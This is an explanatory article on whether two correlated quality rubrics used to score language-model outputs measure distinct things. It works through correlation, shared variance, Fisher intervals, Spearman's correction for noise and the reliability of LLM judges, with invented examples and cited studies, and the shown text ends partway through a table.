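# When two correlated quality rubrics can be treated as complementary

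## What does it mean to score the same outputs with two rubrics?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays, and AI researchers now use them to evaluate the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single rubric often leaves out something that matters. An answer to a medical question can be correct but unreadable, so evaluators may score each answer twice, for instance once for accuracy and once for usefulness.

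The two sets of scores are usually correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. If answers that do well on one rubric nearly always do well on the other, the second rubric may be extra work for no gain. Authors often respond that their rubrics are correlated but still complementary. They may be right, but they may also have little evidence for it. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of how the scores are produced and what a correlation between them measures.

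### Rubrics and the judges who apply them

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. They also require that the criteria divide into mutually independent units and that separate evaluators can check them with the same result. This independence concerns how the criteria are written and does not guarantee that their scores will be uncorrelated. The same answers may score highest on a criterion about facts and a criterion about layout, even if the two share no wording.

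The survey also distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. For example, *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) applies an analytic criterion called "Data Integrity" to AI-written consulting reports. A report gets 0 if it contains fabricated data, 1 if it has multiple factual errors, 2 if it is mostly accurate with one or two minor errors, and 3 if every fact checks out. Without such descriptions, two people could notice the same errors and still disagree about whether the report deserves a 1 or a 2.

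The judge is whoever applies the rubric. In the consulting study, the judges were former management consultants. A cheaper option is to give a language model the rubric and the answer and have it score the answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 17.1% used a language model as judge for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings, while most checked answers against a known correct one. That check isn't possible when the task is to write a report or explain a diagnosis, and *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes language-model judging as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

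A model judge is an imperfect substitute for an expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that correlated model judges' scores with experts' scores. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, where 1 would mean the scores move together perfectly. Model judges also tend to blur criteria when they score several at once, which Rao and Callison-Burch list among their known failures as "criterion conflation." Their software therefore calls the model separately for each criterion.

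### What a rubric is for: constructs

A rubric's construct is the quality it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For AI outputs, the attribute belongs to texts instead of people. Because the attribute is postulated, calling a rubric "usefulness" is a hypothesis about what its scores reflect, and they may in fact reflect something else, such as length or a confident tone.

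Cronbach and Meehl use an invented test to show how easily a correlation can mislead about what a test measures. Suppose scores on the test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the only aim is to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But suppose the test's author offers it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test could instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may sweat when they fail. Choosing between these explanations requires more evidence, such as whether the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, and whether they are unrelated to career aims.

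AI evaluations often lack evidence for construct validity, meaning evidence that a score supports claims about the quality it is named after. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any such evidence. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So different names are not enough to show that two rubrics measure different qualities.

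### An invented example

An invented example with simple numbers will serve throughout. An evaluator collects 200 AI answers. One language-model judge scores each answer twice from 0 to 100, first on rubric A, which covers accuracy and rigour, and then on rubric B, which covers usefulness and clarity. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.80.

Five of the answers are enough to show where such a number comes from.

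| Answer | Score on A | Score on B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Product of the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 65 | −20 | −5 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | −10 | −10 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | +10 | +10 | 100 |
| 5 | 90 | 75 | +20 | +5 | 100 |

Both columns of scores have a mean of 70, but the scores on A spread more widely around it. Variance puts a number on this spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean. For A the squared distances are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, which gives a variance of 200. For B they are 25, 100, 0, 100 and 25, which gives 50. Variance is the raw material of everything that follows. If the judge had given every answer 70 on B, the variance would be zero and there would be nothing to correlate. (This is a real danger: a language model that scores directly on a five-point scale can give most answers the same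 mark, as Rao and Callison-Burch note.)

The last column shows whether the scores move together. The product is positive when an answer is above the mean on both rubrics or below it on both, and negative when it is above on one and below on the other. Here no product is negative, and the average is 80. That average depends on the units of the two scales, and dividing it by both standard deviations removes this dependence. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances, about 14.1 for A and 7.1 for B, and their product is 100. The result, 80 / 100 = 0.80, is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1, where all the points lie on a falling straight line, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where all the points lie on a rising straight line.

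The correlation r ignores how high the scores are and how widely they spread. If the judge added 10 points to every score on B, r would still be 0.80. Scores can therefore be highly correlated without agreeing, because agreement requires the scores to be the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns against confusing correlation with agreement when comparing judges.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of the answers. From best to worst, the order on A is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and on B it is 4, 5, 3, 1, 2. Two neighbouring pairs have changed places, and Spearman's coefficient also comes to 0.80. Adding a very bad sixth answer that scores 10 on both rubrics raises Pearson's r to 0.94 and Spearman's coefficient to 0.89, although the first five answers' scores are unchanged. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the general rule that Pearson's coefficient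 puts more weight on extreme values, so when it exceeds Spearman's, the correlation depends largely on items at the ends of the scale. Among 200 answers, a few very bad ones could account for much of an r of 0.80, even if the two rubrics order the ordinary answers quite differently.

The invented figure is close to what researchers find in practice. In *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions*, Aljaafari, Aljumah and colleagues (2026) had four neurologists score 100 answers from four chatbots. The neurologists rated accuracy from 1, for seriously misleading answers, to 5, for up-to-date answers that need only minor adjustments. They also rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the two was 0.769. A third instrument, which covered things like whether an answer named its sources and admitted uncertainty, correlated only 0.499 with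 overall quality and 0.412 with accuracy. Scores clustered near the top, with each neurologist's accuracy ratings averaging about 4.7 out of 5, so the coefficients describe how the neurologists ranked mostly good answers.

### "Correlated but not redundant"

Asthana and colleagues scored each consulting report with both pass-or-fail checks and an expert's rubric. They report a rank correlation of 0.80 between the two, "confirming the two scoring layers are correlated but not redundant". Their paper has other analyses that bear on whether each part of the scoring is worth including, but the correlation is the only evidence in this sentence. A value of 0.80 shows that the layers are correlated, but it supports "not redundant" only in that it is less than 1.

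That is a weak test, because almost any pair of scores would pass it. If the judge in the invented example applied rubric A to the same 200 answers on Monday and again on Tuesday, some answers would get 70 one day and 75 the next, so the correlation between the two days would fall short of 1. By that test, the two sets of scores are "not redundant", but nobody would call them complementary. Some of the gap between 0.80 and 1 is this kind of noise. How much depends on the scores' reliability, meaning how closely they would match if the judge scored the answers again.

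The opposite mistake is to drop rubric B because 0.80 looks high. Cronbach and Meehl allowed one test to replace another only if neither has more than a trace of repeatable variance that the other does not share. Otherwise, they held, one must keep both measures or investigate what each reflects. A correlation of 0.80 does not establish whether two rubrics meet this condition, because r alone does not separate variance that would recur on a second scoring from noise.

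### Four meanings of "complementary"

Part of the difficulty lies in the word. An author who calls rubrics A and B complementary could be making any of these claims:

1. A and B measure different constructs. Accuracy is one quality of an answer, usefulness is another, and each rubric captures its own.
2. B adds information. Someone who already has the scores on A can predict an outcome that matters, such as whether users act on an answer, better with the scores on B as well.
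3. B changes decisions. An evaluator with both scores accepts different answers, or picks a different model, from an evaluator who has only A.
4. A and B count as separate evidence. High scores on both justify more confidence in an answer than a high score on one, much as two independent witnesses are more convincing than one.

Later sections test these claims one by one. They need separate tests because each can be true while another is false.

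Whether two rubrics measure different constructs is a separate question from whether the second adds information to the first. Accuracy and usefulness are different qualities, but in a collection where every wrong answer also happens to be muddled, a usefulness rubric would add almost nothing to an accuracy rubric. Conversely, if two people each write an imperfect rubric for accuracy, the second rubric adds information even though both target the same construct, because the average of the two scores would probably be a more reliable measure of accuracy than either score alone.

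Whether adding rubric B changes which answers pass depends on the threshold. In the five-row table, if the evaluator accepts answers that score at least 70 on every rubric used, answers 3, 4 and 5 pass with A alone, and adding B changes nothing. At a threshold of 80, answers 4 and 5 pass with A alone, but only answer 4 passes with both. The scores and their correlation are the same in both cases. A changed decision also does not prove that B adds information. If B were A minus the roll of a die, some answers just above the threshold on A would fall below it on B, and the evaluator would reject them only because of the roll.

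The migraine study is a milder case. The four chatbots differed significantly in overall quality, with DeepSeek scoring above ChatGPT, but not in accuracy (p = 0.072). A clinic choosing a chatbot on accuracy alone would have had no clear winner. Still, that p-value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and DeepSeek's average accuracy was also slightly above ChatGPT's. Adding the quality scale therefore made an existing lean clearer without reversing the choice.

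Whether two scores provide separate evidence depends on where they come from as well as on what they measure. In the invented example, one language model reads an answer and gives it both scores. If a confident tone misleads the model about accuracy, the same tone may well raise its usefulness score. Two high scores would then provide little more evidence than one, even if accuracy and usefulness are different things. By contrast, if two experts apply rubric A to the same answer without consulting each other, their agreement provides some evidence even though they measure a single construct.

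## What does a correlation of 0.80 say about shared and unexplained variance?

Most writers square a correlation to get the share of variance explained. *Coefficient of Determination*, a University of Connecticut teaching page, gives the example of a reading test and a verbal IQ test that correlate 0.80. A researcher might square this and report 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. In the invented example, where the rubrics also correlate 0.80, rubric A would account for 64% of the variance in rubric B's scores and leave 36% unexplained. The arithmetic is right, but "account for" has a narrow meaning here.

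### Where the 64% comes from

The 64% describes how well a straight line predicts one score from the other. For the five answers in the earlier table, the line that predicts B from A with the smallest squared errors passes through both means. Its slope is the average product of the distances from the means (80) divided by the variance of A (200), which is 0.4, so each extra point on A raises the predicted score on B by 0.4 points.

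| Answer | Score on A | Score on B | Guess for B from the line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 65 | 62 | +3 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 66 | −6 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 74 | +6 |
| 5 | 90 | 75 | 78 | −3 |

The scores on B have a variance of 50, of which the guesses account for 32 (64%) and the errors for 18 (36%). In any data with correlation r, the guesses account for r² of the variance and the errors for the rest. This is because, once both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best guess for B is r times the score on A, so the guesses have a variance of r².

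A correlation of 0.80 means that 64% of the variance is explained whichever score is used to predict the other, so the figure has no direction. UConn's page defines it as the variability in one score that "can be attributed to" variability in the other. That wording is too strong for two rubrics, because one judge gave both scores to the same answer, and a high score on A does not produce a high score on B.

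### How far apart the two scores can still be

The 36% is a share of variance, which is measured in squared points. Its square root is 0.60, so the errors in predicting B from A have a standard deviation 0.60 times that of B. Suppose the 200 scores on B have a standard deviation of 10 points. Guesses of the mean will typically be off by about 10 points, and predictions from A by about 6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them are smaller than about 12 points. An answer with a predicted 70 on B could easily get 60 or 80.

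Order is another way to see the gap. Pick two answers at random. How likely is it that the one with the higher score on A also has the higher score on B? For normally distributed scores the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which for r = 0.80 is 0.5 + 0.927/3.142, or about 0.795. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a set of lecture notes, credits the formula to a 1994 paper by Dunlap and tabulates it for a range of correlations. So the two rubrics put about 20% of pairs in opposite orders. The five answers happen to match this, with two of their ten pairs swapped. Among 200 answers there are 19,900 pairs, and the rubrics would disagree about the order of roughly 4,100 of them.

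Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) point out in *Common language effect size for correlations* that, for positive correlations, the same number (here 0.795) is also the probability that an answer above average on A is above average on B.

Most pairs of answers that the two rubrics rank in opposite orders have similar scores. If both rubrics have a standard deviation of 10 points, two answers that differ by 2.5 points on A have about a 41% chance of being in the opposite order on B. The chance falls to about 17% for a 10-point difference and 3% for a 20-point difference. An evaluator separating good answers from terrible ones would rarely notice a difference between the rubrics, but one ranking the ten best answers would notice it often.

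As the correlation rises, the variance a line predicts grows, while the leftover spread and the share of reversed pairs shrink:

| Correlation | Variance a line predicts | Leftover spread, as a fraction of B's standard deviation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.87 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 0.44 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.31 | 10% |
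| 0.99 | 98% | 0.14 | 5% |

Even at 0.95, the rubrics reverse one pair in ten, and noise alone could do that.

### When the share is r and not r squared

There is a second way to turn 0.80 into a share, and it gives 80%. It applies when neither score is the source of the other and both depend equally on something else, such as the real quality of the answer. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write A = S + E and B = S + F. S is the common source, E is whatever affects only the score on A, and F is whatever affects only the score on B. The three are uncorrelated.
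2. Choose the scale so that A and B each have a variance of 1, and call the variance of S c. Then c is the share of each score's variance that comes from the common source.
3. The correlation is now the average product of the two scores' distances from their means. Products of uncorrelated parts average to zero, so only S times S remains, and its average is c. Therefore r = c.

In this model, a correlation of 0.80 means that the common source S accounts for 80% of the variance in each score, and the other 20% is unique to that score. The squared correlation is lower, at 64%, because rubric A measures S imperfectly. A captures 80% of the variance in S, and S accounts for 80% of the variance in B, so A explains 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the variance in B. The remaining 36% consists of the 20% unique to B and another 16% that comes from S but that A does not capture. Nearly half of the variance left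 unexplained therefore comes from the source the two rubrics share.

Del Giudice (2021), in *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, gives two standard cases in which the correlation should not be squared. The correlation between identical twins who grew up apart directly estimates heritability, the share of a trait's variance that comes from genes. The correlation between two parallel forms of a test directly estimates the test's reliability. For both points, Del Giudice cites Daniel Ozer's 1985 article "Correlation and the coefficient of determination" and an editorial by Wendy Johnson. Johnson's editorial, *Correlation and explaining variance* (2011), distinguishes using a correlation itself as a measure of effect size from using it to estimate how much of one measure's variance another accounts for.

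An evaluator who wants to know whether scores on rubric A could stand in for scores on rubric B is making a prediction, so the relevant share of variance is 64%. One who asks how much of the variance in each score comes from a shared influence needs the common-source model, which gives 80% only if both scores depend on that source equally. Equal dependence is plausible when one judge applies the same rubric twice, but it is a guess when one rubric covers accuracy and the other usefulness.

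If A and B depend unequally on the common source, the shares of their variance that it explains multiply to r², which is 0.64 here. If A consists entirely of the common source, the source explains 100% of A's variance and 64% of B's, and the squared reading is correct. If the source explains 70% of A's variance, it must explain about 91% of B's. A correlation of 0.80 is consistent with all of these cases. It also does not identify the common source, which could be quality, the judge's general impression of the answer, or the answer's length.

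### The dispute over squaring

Psychologists have argued for decades about squaring correlations, mostly small ones. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call squaring "actively misleading" as a way to judge the size of an effect, and give an example from a statistics textbook. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins each coin that lands heads. The winnings correlate 0.447 with the nickel's result and 0.894 with the dime's. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime look four times as important. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, which matches the ratio of the unsquared correlations.

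They object to critics who square a correlation to make it look negligible. In 1968 Walter Mischel dismissed personality tests, arguing that a correlation of 0.30 with behaviour "accounts for less than 10 percent of the relevant variance". People who defend a second rubric have a similar incentive to square, because 64% makes the overlap between their rubrics look smaller than 0.80 does.

Squaring a correlation is useful because variances add up and correlations do not. The coin game's 20% and 80% make 100%, while 0.447 and 0.894 make 1.34, which is meaningless. Del Giudice, who sides with Funder and Ozer on effect sizes, accepts this advantage. So anyone who wants to divide the leftover into noise and something more interesting has to work with variances. But the resulting shares are not sizes on the scoring scale. A split of 64 to 36 is nearly two to one in variance, but in points, the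 part of B that A predicts has a standard deviation of 0.80 and the leftover part has one of 0.60, a ratio of four to three.

In a reply to Funder and Ozer on his website, *The reporting of effect sizes* (2019), Paul Barrett objected that they defended small effects by comparing them with other small effects. He argued that a finding should be judged by how accurately it describes or predicts the thing in question, and complained that their article had no scatterplot showing decision-makers what a weak correlation looks like. Whether or not his objection holds for correlations of 0.05, it is reasonable to ask for this kind of information about rubrics. Errors of 6 points and one reversed pair in five are easier to judge than a correlation of 0.80 or 64% shared variance.

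Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r^2 as an effect size statistic*, approaches the dispute using yes-or-no variables and asks how well findings match a prediction. Suppose rubrics A and B only pass or fail an answer, and each passes 100 of the 200 answers. A correlation of 0.80 then means that they give the same verdict on 180 answers, or 90%. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The rubrics' agreement is therefore 40 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, or 80%, which matches the unsquared correlation.

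### What the coefficient leaves out

None of these figures depends on how harsh the rubrics are. The strict version of the intraclass correlation, however, falls when two sets of scores differ in level. In the invented example, it is 0.80 if both rubrics have the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 points. Lowering every score on B by 10 points reduces it to 0.53, while r stays at 0.80.

The two statistics also differ in real data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and language-model ratings of 300 samples of AI behaviour. For guardedness, the correlation was 0.60 and the intraclass correlation was 0.51. The gap can be much larger. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that one model judge scored on average 23 points above human raters and another 10 points above, a difference that correlation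 does not measure.

Two judges who apply the same rubric should give the same score, but scores on two different rubrics need not match, because 70 for accuracy and 70 for usefulness are not the same quantity. A difference in level between the rubrics matters when an evaluator sets one pass mark for both.

Curved relations are a more serious problem, because the part of the relation that a straight line misses counts as unexplained variance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of teaching with experts' ratings, notes that Pearson's coefficient can be zero even if one variable completely determines the other, for example if y = x² and the values of x are symmetric around zero. According to the paper, there is no reason to assume in advance that two sets of ratings are linearly related. Raters might agree about very good and very bad lessons but disagree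 about middling ones. The paper therefore also uses distance correlation, which detects any kind of dependence.

A milder curve can produce the 0.80 correlation in the invented example. Suppose the 200 answers are split evenly among scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on A. Rubric B gives 50 to the lowest group, 74 to the next and 80 to the rest. The correlation is 0.80, so a straight line leaves 36% of the variance in B unexplained, even though the score on A fully determines the score on B. The 36% comes from the curve, which flattens because B doesn't distinguish between answers that score 70 or more on A, and not from noise or a second quality.

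Comparing Pearson's coefficient with Spearman's is a quick check for a curved relationship. Here Spearman's is 0.89, well above Pearson's. A plot of the 200 points would show the curve immediately. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which seven language models scored the same texts, reports both coefficients for every pair of models.

Scores that bunch at the top can lower a correlation even without a curve, because they have little spread. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), model judges assessed whether pairs of database records referred to the same thing. Over all pairs, the judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores. Among the matching pairs, under prompts that revealed the correct label, the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.41. The paper suggests that the label may have biased the judges, but it also notes that the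 human annotators had scored every matching pair high, and that this lack of spread lowers a rank correlation by itself. With about 50 pairs in each group, the data could not show which explanation was right.

Narrowing the range of quality lowers the correlation. If the 200 answers have normal scores and a correlation of 0.80, the expected correlation among the 100 that score best on A is about 0.63. The "unexplained" share rises from 36% to 61%, although the rubrics, the judge and the size of the errors are unchanged. An evaluator who compares only strong models could report the lower figure as evidence that the rubrics are complementary. Widening the range has the opposite effect. The psychometric study drew its 300 samples evenly from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores, and it warns that this improves its agreement figures.

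### The margin of error

The correlation of 0.80 is an estimate from 200 answers, and another 200 from the same source would give a somewhat different value. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, its estimates spread further downward than upward, so an interval of plus or minus two standard errors works badly. Schulze (2004) reports advice not to treat the coefficient as normally distributed with fewer than 500 cases.

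Fisher's transformation, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, gets around this by stretching the scale near 1:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For r = 0.80, Fisher's z is half the natural logarithm of 9, or 1.099. Estimates of z are close to normally distributed, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.071 for 200 answers. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 0.959 to 1.238, which corresponds to correlations of 0.74 to 0.84.

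The interval for the unexplained share of variance runs from 29% to 45%. With only 30 answers, the correlation could lie anywhere from 0.62 to 0.90 and the unexplained share from 19% to 62%, so a small study provides very little information about that share. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If they come from four chatbots responding to the same 50 questions, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

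Two hundred thousand answers would give an almost exact estimate of the correlation, but each score would be as noisy as before. A narrow confidence interval therefore does not show that the unexplained variance is meaningful.

### What the 36% may contain

*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) scored the same 199 AI-written hints on two rubrics, one rebuilt from the published definitions of an earlier system called LlamaPIE and the other LlamaPIE's own prompt. The scores correlated at 0.127, far lower than the correlation between A and B, which leaves 98% of the variance unexplained. The paper treated this as a problem, reasoning that two rubrics for the same construct should agree, although the logic of "correlated but not redundant" would make them an almost ideal pair. Partly because of this result, it based no claim on the rebuilt rubric.

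One judge in the study also scored the same items twice, and the two rounds correlated at 0.672. Squaring that leaves 55% of the variance unexplained, even though both rounds used the same rubric. The common-source reading fits better here, because both rounds depend equally on the same judge's view of the same items. On that reading, about 67% of the variance is repeatable and about 33% is noise.

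The 36% in the invented example can include the same kind of noise, from both rubrics. Noise in B adds to the unexplained variance because nothing can predict it, and noise in A adds to it by making A's predictions of B less accurate. Only rubric-specific variance, the repeatable part of B that A does not capture, supports a claim that the rubrics are distinct, and it may make up none, some or all of the 36%.

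If A and B are two wordings of one accuracy rubric, and noise makes up 20% of the variance in each score, the correlation is 0.80 and the rubric-specific variance is zero. If the judge would instead give exactly the same scores every time, and the correlation is still 0.80, all of the 36% of variance left unexplained is repeatable. Scoring the 200 answers a second time would distinguish the two cases, because the new scores would match the old ones only in the second.

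## How much of the unexplained variance is scoring noise?

Suppose the judge scores the 200 answers a second time, and each rubric's new scores correlate 0.85 with its old ones. The scores' reliability, the share of their variance that would recur on rescoring, is then an estimated 85%, and the other 15% is noise.

### The highest correlation that noise allows

Scoring noise pulls the correlation between two rubrics towards zero, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much. His derivation treats each score as noise plus a repeatable part, which is the average score the judge would give the answer over many scorings.

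1. Write A = P + E and B = Q + F. P and Q are the repeatable parts. E and F are noise, uncorrelated with P, with Q and with each other.
2. Choose the scale so that A and B each have a variance of 1. The variance of P is then the reliability of A, and the variance of Q is the reliability of B.
3. The correlation r is the average product of the two scores' distances from their means. Products that involve noise average to zero, so only P times Q contributes to r.
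4. Dividing r by the standard deviations of P and Q gives the correlation between P and Q. Those standard deviations are the square roots of the two reliabilities.

The result is Spearman's correction:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If A and B measured exactly the same thing, P and Q would be perfectly correlated and the corrected correlation would be 1. The observed r would then equal the square root in the formula, which is 0.85 when both reliabilities are 0.85. An author who wants to show that A and B differ should therefore compare the observed 0.80 with 0.85 instead of with 1. The corrected correlation is 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94.

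### Splitting the 36%

The same quantities divide the unexplained variance in B into three parts.

1. Noise in B is 1 − 0.85, or 15% of B's variance.
2. Without noise, A would explain 0.64 / 0.85 = 75.3% of the variance in B, where the noisy scores explain 64%. The noise in A therefore costs 11.3%.
3. The repeatable part of B makes up 85% of its variance. A noise-free A would explain 75.3%, which leaves 9.7% as rubric-specific variance.

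About 26 of the 36 percentage points are therefore noise, and about 10 could support a claim that the rubrics are distinct. If scores on B have a standard deviation of 10 points, the rubric-specific part has a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with nearly 4 for the noise in a single score on B.

The split is very sensitive to the reliability. With r fixed at 0.80 and equal reliabilities for the two rubrics, it changes as follows:

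| Reliability of each rubric | Corrected correlation | Noise in B | Lost to noise in A | Rubric-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 10% | 7% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 36% |

*A standard for test reliability in group research* observes that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has little effect on a study's outcome. That holds when a researcher wants to detect whether two measures are related at all, but whether two strongly correlated rubrics differ depends on where their reliabilities fall between 0.80 and 1.

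An evaluator can also reduce the noise directly by averaging repeated scores. If the judge scores every answer four times on each rubric, the reliability of the averages rises from 0.85 to about 0.96. The correlation between A and B should then rise from 0.80 to about 0.90, and the unexplained share should fall from 36% to 19%, with no change to either rubric. If the rubrics were redundant, the correlation would rise to about 0.96. Averaging costs more than the correction, but it improves the scores as well as the estimate. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* cites cautions from the psychologist Muchinsky that the correction is no substitute for precise measurement and does not improve a measure's power to predict. Someone predicting a score on B from a single noisy score on A still has only a correlation of 0.80 to rely on.

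### How precise is the corrected correlation?

The Fisher interval for the observed correlation was 0.74 to 0.84. Dividing both ends by 0.85 gives about 0.88 to 0.99 for the corrected correlation, so the rubric-specific share could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

This interval is too narrow because it treats 0.85 as known, although 0.85 is also estimated from a sample. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows how to include the uncertainty in the two reliabilities along with that in the correlation. If the evaluator estimates each reliability from one rescoring of the 200 answers, Moss's formula gives an interval from about 0.875 to just above 1, which Moss would cut off at 1, so the evaluator cannot quite rule out that A and B measure the same thing. The formula assumes that the three estimates are independent, which is false when they come from one set of answers, but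 Moss's simulations suggest that the interval is then slightly too wide, if anything.

The difference matters most when the scores are noisy. In simulations with heavy-tailed data, reliabilities of about 0.60 and a true correlation of 0.90, the usual 95% interval contained the true value in only 52% to 82% of cases. Moss's interval contained it in 87% to 92%.

A corrected correlation can even exceed 1. Moss gives a real example in which 488 sixth-graders took two self-concept questionnaires. The scores correlated 0.57, which leaves 68% of the variance unexplained and could suggest that the questionnaires measure two constructs. But the reliabilities were only 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation is 1.03. A true correlation cannot be that high, but the corrected value is a ratio of estimates, and chance can raise the numerator and lower the denominator. *Why many studies of individual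 differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* contains a small simulation based on realistic values for inhibition tasks, which test how well people suppress an automatic response. The true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

Schumacker advises reporting a corrected value above 1 as 1.0. That is reasonable when chance is the cause, but it can hide a broken assumption. Step 1 of the derivation requires the noise in A to be uncorrelated with the noise in B. If the judge writes both scores in a single response, one careless reading of an answer may lower both. In the extreme case, where the rubrics measure the same thing and share all their noise, r would be 1 and the corrected value 1 / 0.85 = 1.18. Milder cases are harder to notice. If the repeatable parts correlate 0.80 and the noise in the two scores correlates 0.50, the corrected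 value is 0.89, which is plausible but should be 0.80. An evaluator who has scored everything twice can avoid the problem by correlating the first round's scores on A with the second round's scores on B, since those two sets share no response.

### Which reliability?

So far, reliability has meant agreement between two scorings by one judge with one rubric. This is the easiest kind to measure, and it varies widely among language models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for the newer GPT-4.1-mini. If rubrics A and B each had a reliability of 0.77, a correlation of 0.80 between them would rise to 1.04 after correction, and there would be no evidence of a second quality.

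At the other extreme, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) mentions a pilot in which a judge scored 20 answers twice and returned identical scores. A reliability of 1 would mean that the whole 36% is rubric-specific variance. But repeated scoring with a fixed prompt captures only the randomness in response generation, much of which evaluators can remove by lowering the temperature setting. In an audit of essay judges, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that the chosen temperature was responsible for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. Even if a judge's score never changes, it may still depend on incidental wording, such as the rubric author's choice of synonym, and removing the randomness does not remove that dependence.

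Zhu therefore recommends varying the wording of the instruction, because anyone who deploys a judge commits to one phrasing and its error. Zhu adds that three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate. Varying the wording is also the more relevant kind of repetition for testing the claim that A and B measure different constructs. If a careful rewording of rubric B correlates only 0.80 with the original, then rubric A predicts B's scores as well as a second version of B does. Likewise, in the table above, lowering both reliabilities from 0.85 to 0.80 removes all the rubric-specific variance.

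Two rounds of scoring by the same judge can agree much more closely than two rubrics for the same construct. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, a study of AI-written hints, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.13, respectively. Correcting for noise with the 0.67 would leave much of the variance looking distinct, even though the rubrics were supposed to be interchangeable.

An evaluator can't safely estimate judging noise from how consistently a checklist's items rank the answers. Textbooks call this consistency coefficient a reliability, and computing it requires no second scoring, but it can be low even when every verdict is correct. Zhu tested one such coefficient, KR-20, which applies to yes-or-no items. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu knew the correct verdict for every item because the answers had been built to contain particular statements.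 KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts, about 5% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. An evaluator who used 0.52 as the judge's reliability in Spearman's formula would attribute 48% of the variance to judging noise when there might be hardly any.

Every kind of reliability also depends on how widely the answers vary in quality. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on this variation, even though the judge's error rate was fixed at 4.72%. Reliability is a share of variance, so the same amount of noise lowers it more when the answers are alike. In the invented example, replacing the 200 answers with a set that had half the repeatable variance would lower the reliability from 0.85 to 0.74, even if the judge were no noisier. The reliability in the formula should therefore come from the same answers as the correlation. A figure from another paper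 can be badly wrong even if it describes the same judge and rubric.

### One rubric, seven judges

The remaining option is to give the same rubric to a different judge. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, score managers' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls held by large American companies in 2024. The answers averaged about 3,900 words a call. Every model received the same definitions, scales and instructions, with temperature set to 0, and scored thirteen measures, such as sentiment, climate risk and how clearly the managers answered.

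Across all measures, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It depended heavily on the construct:

| Measure | Average correlation between two models | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
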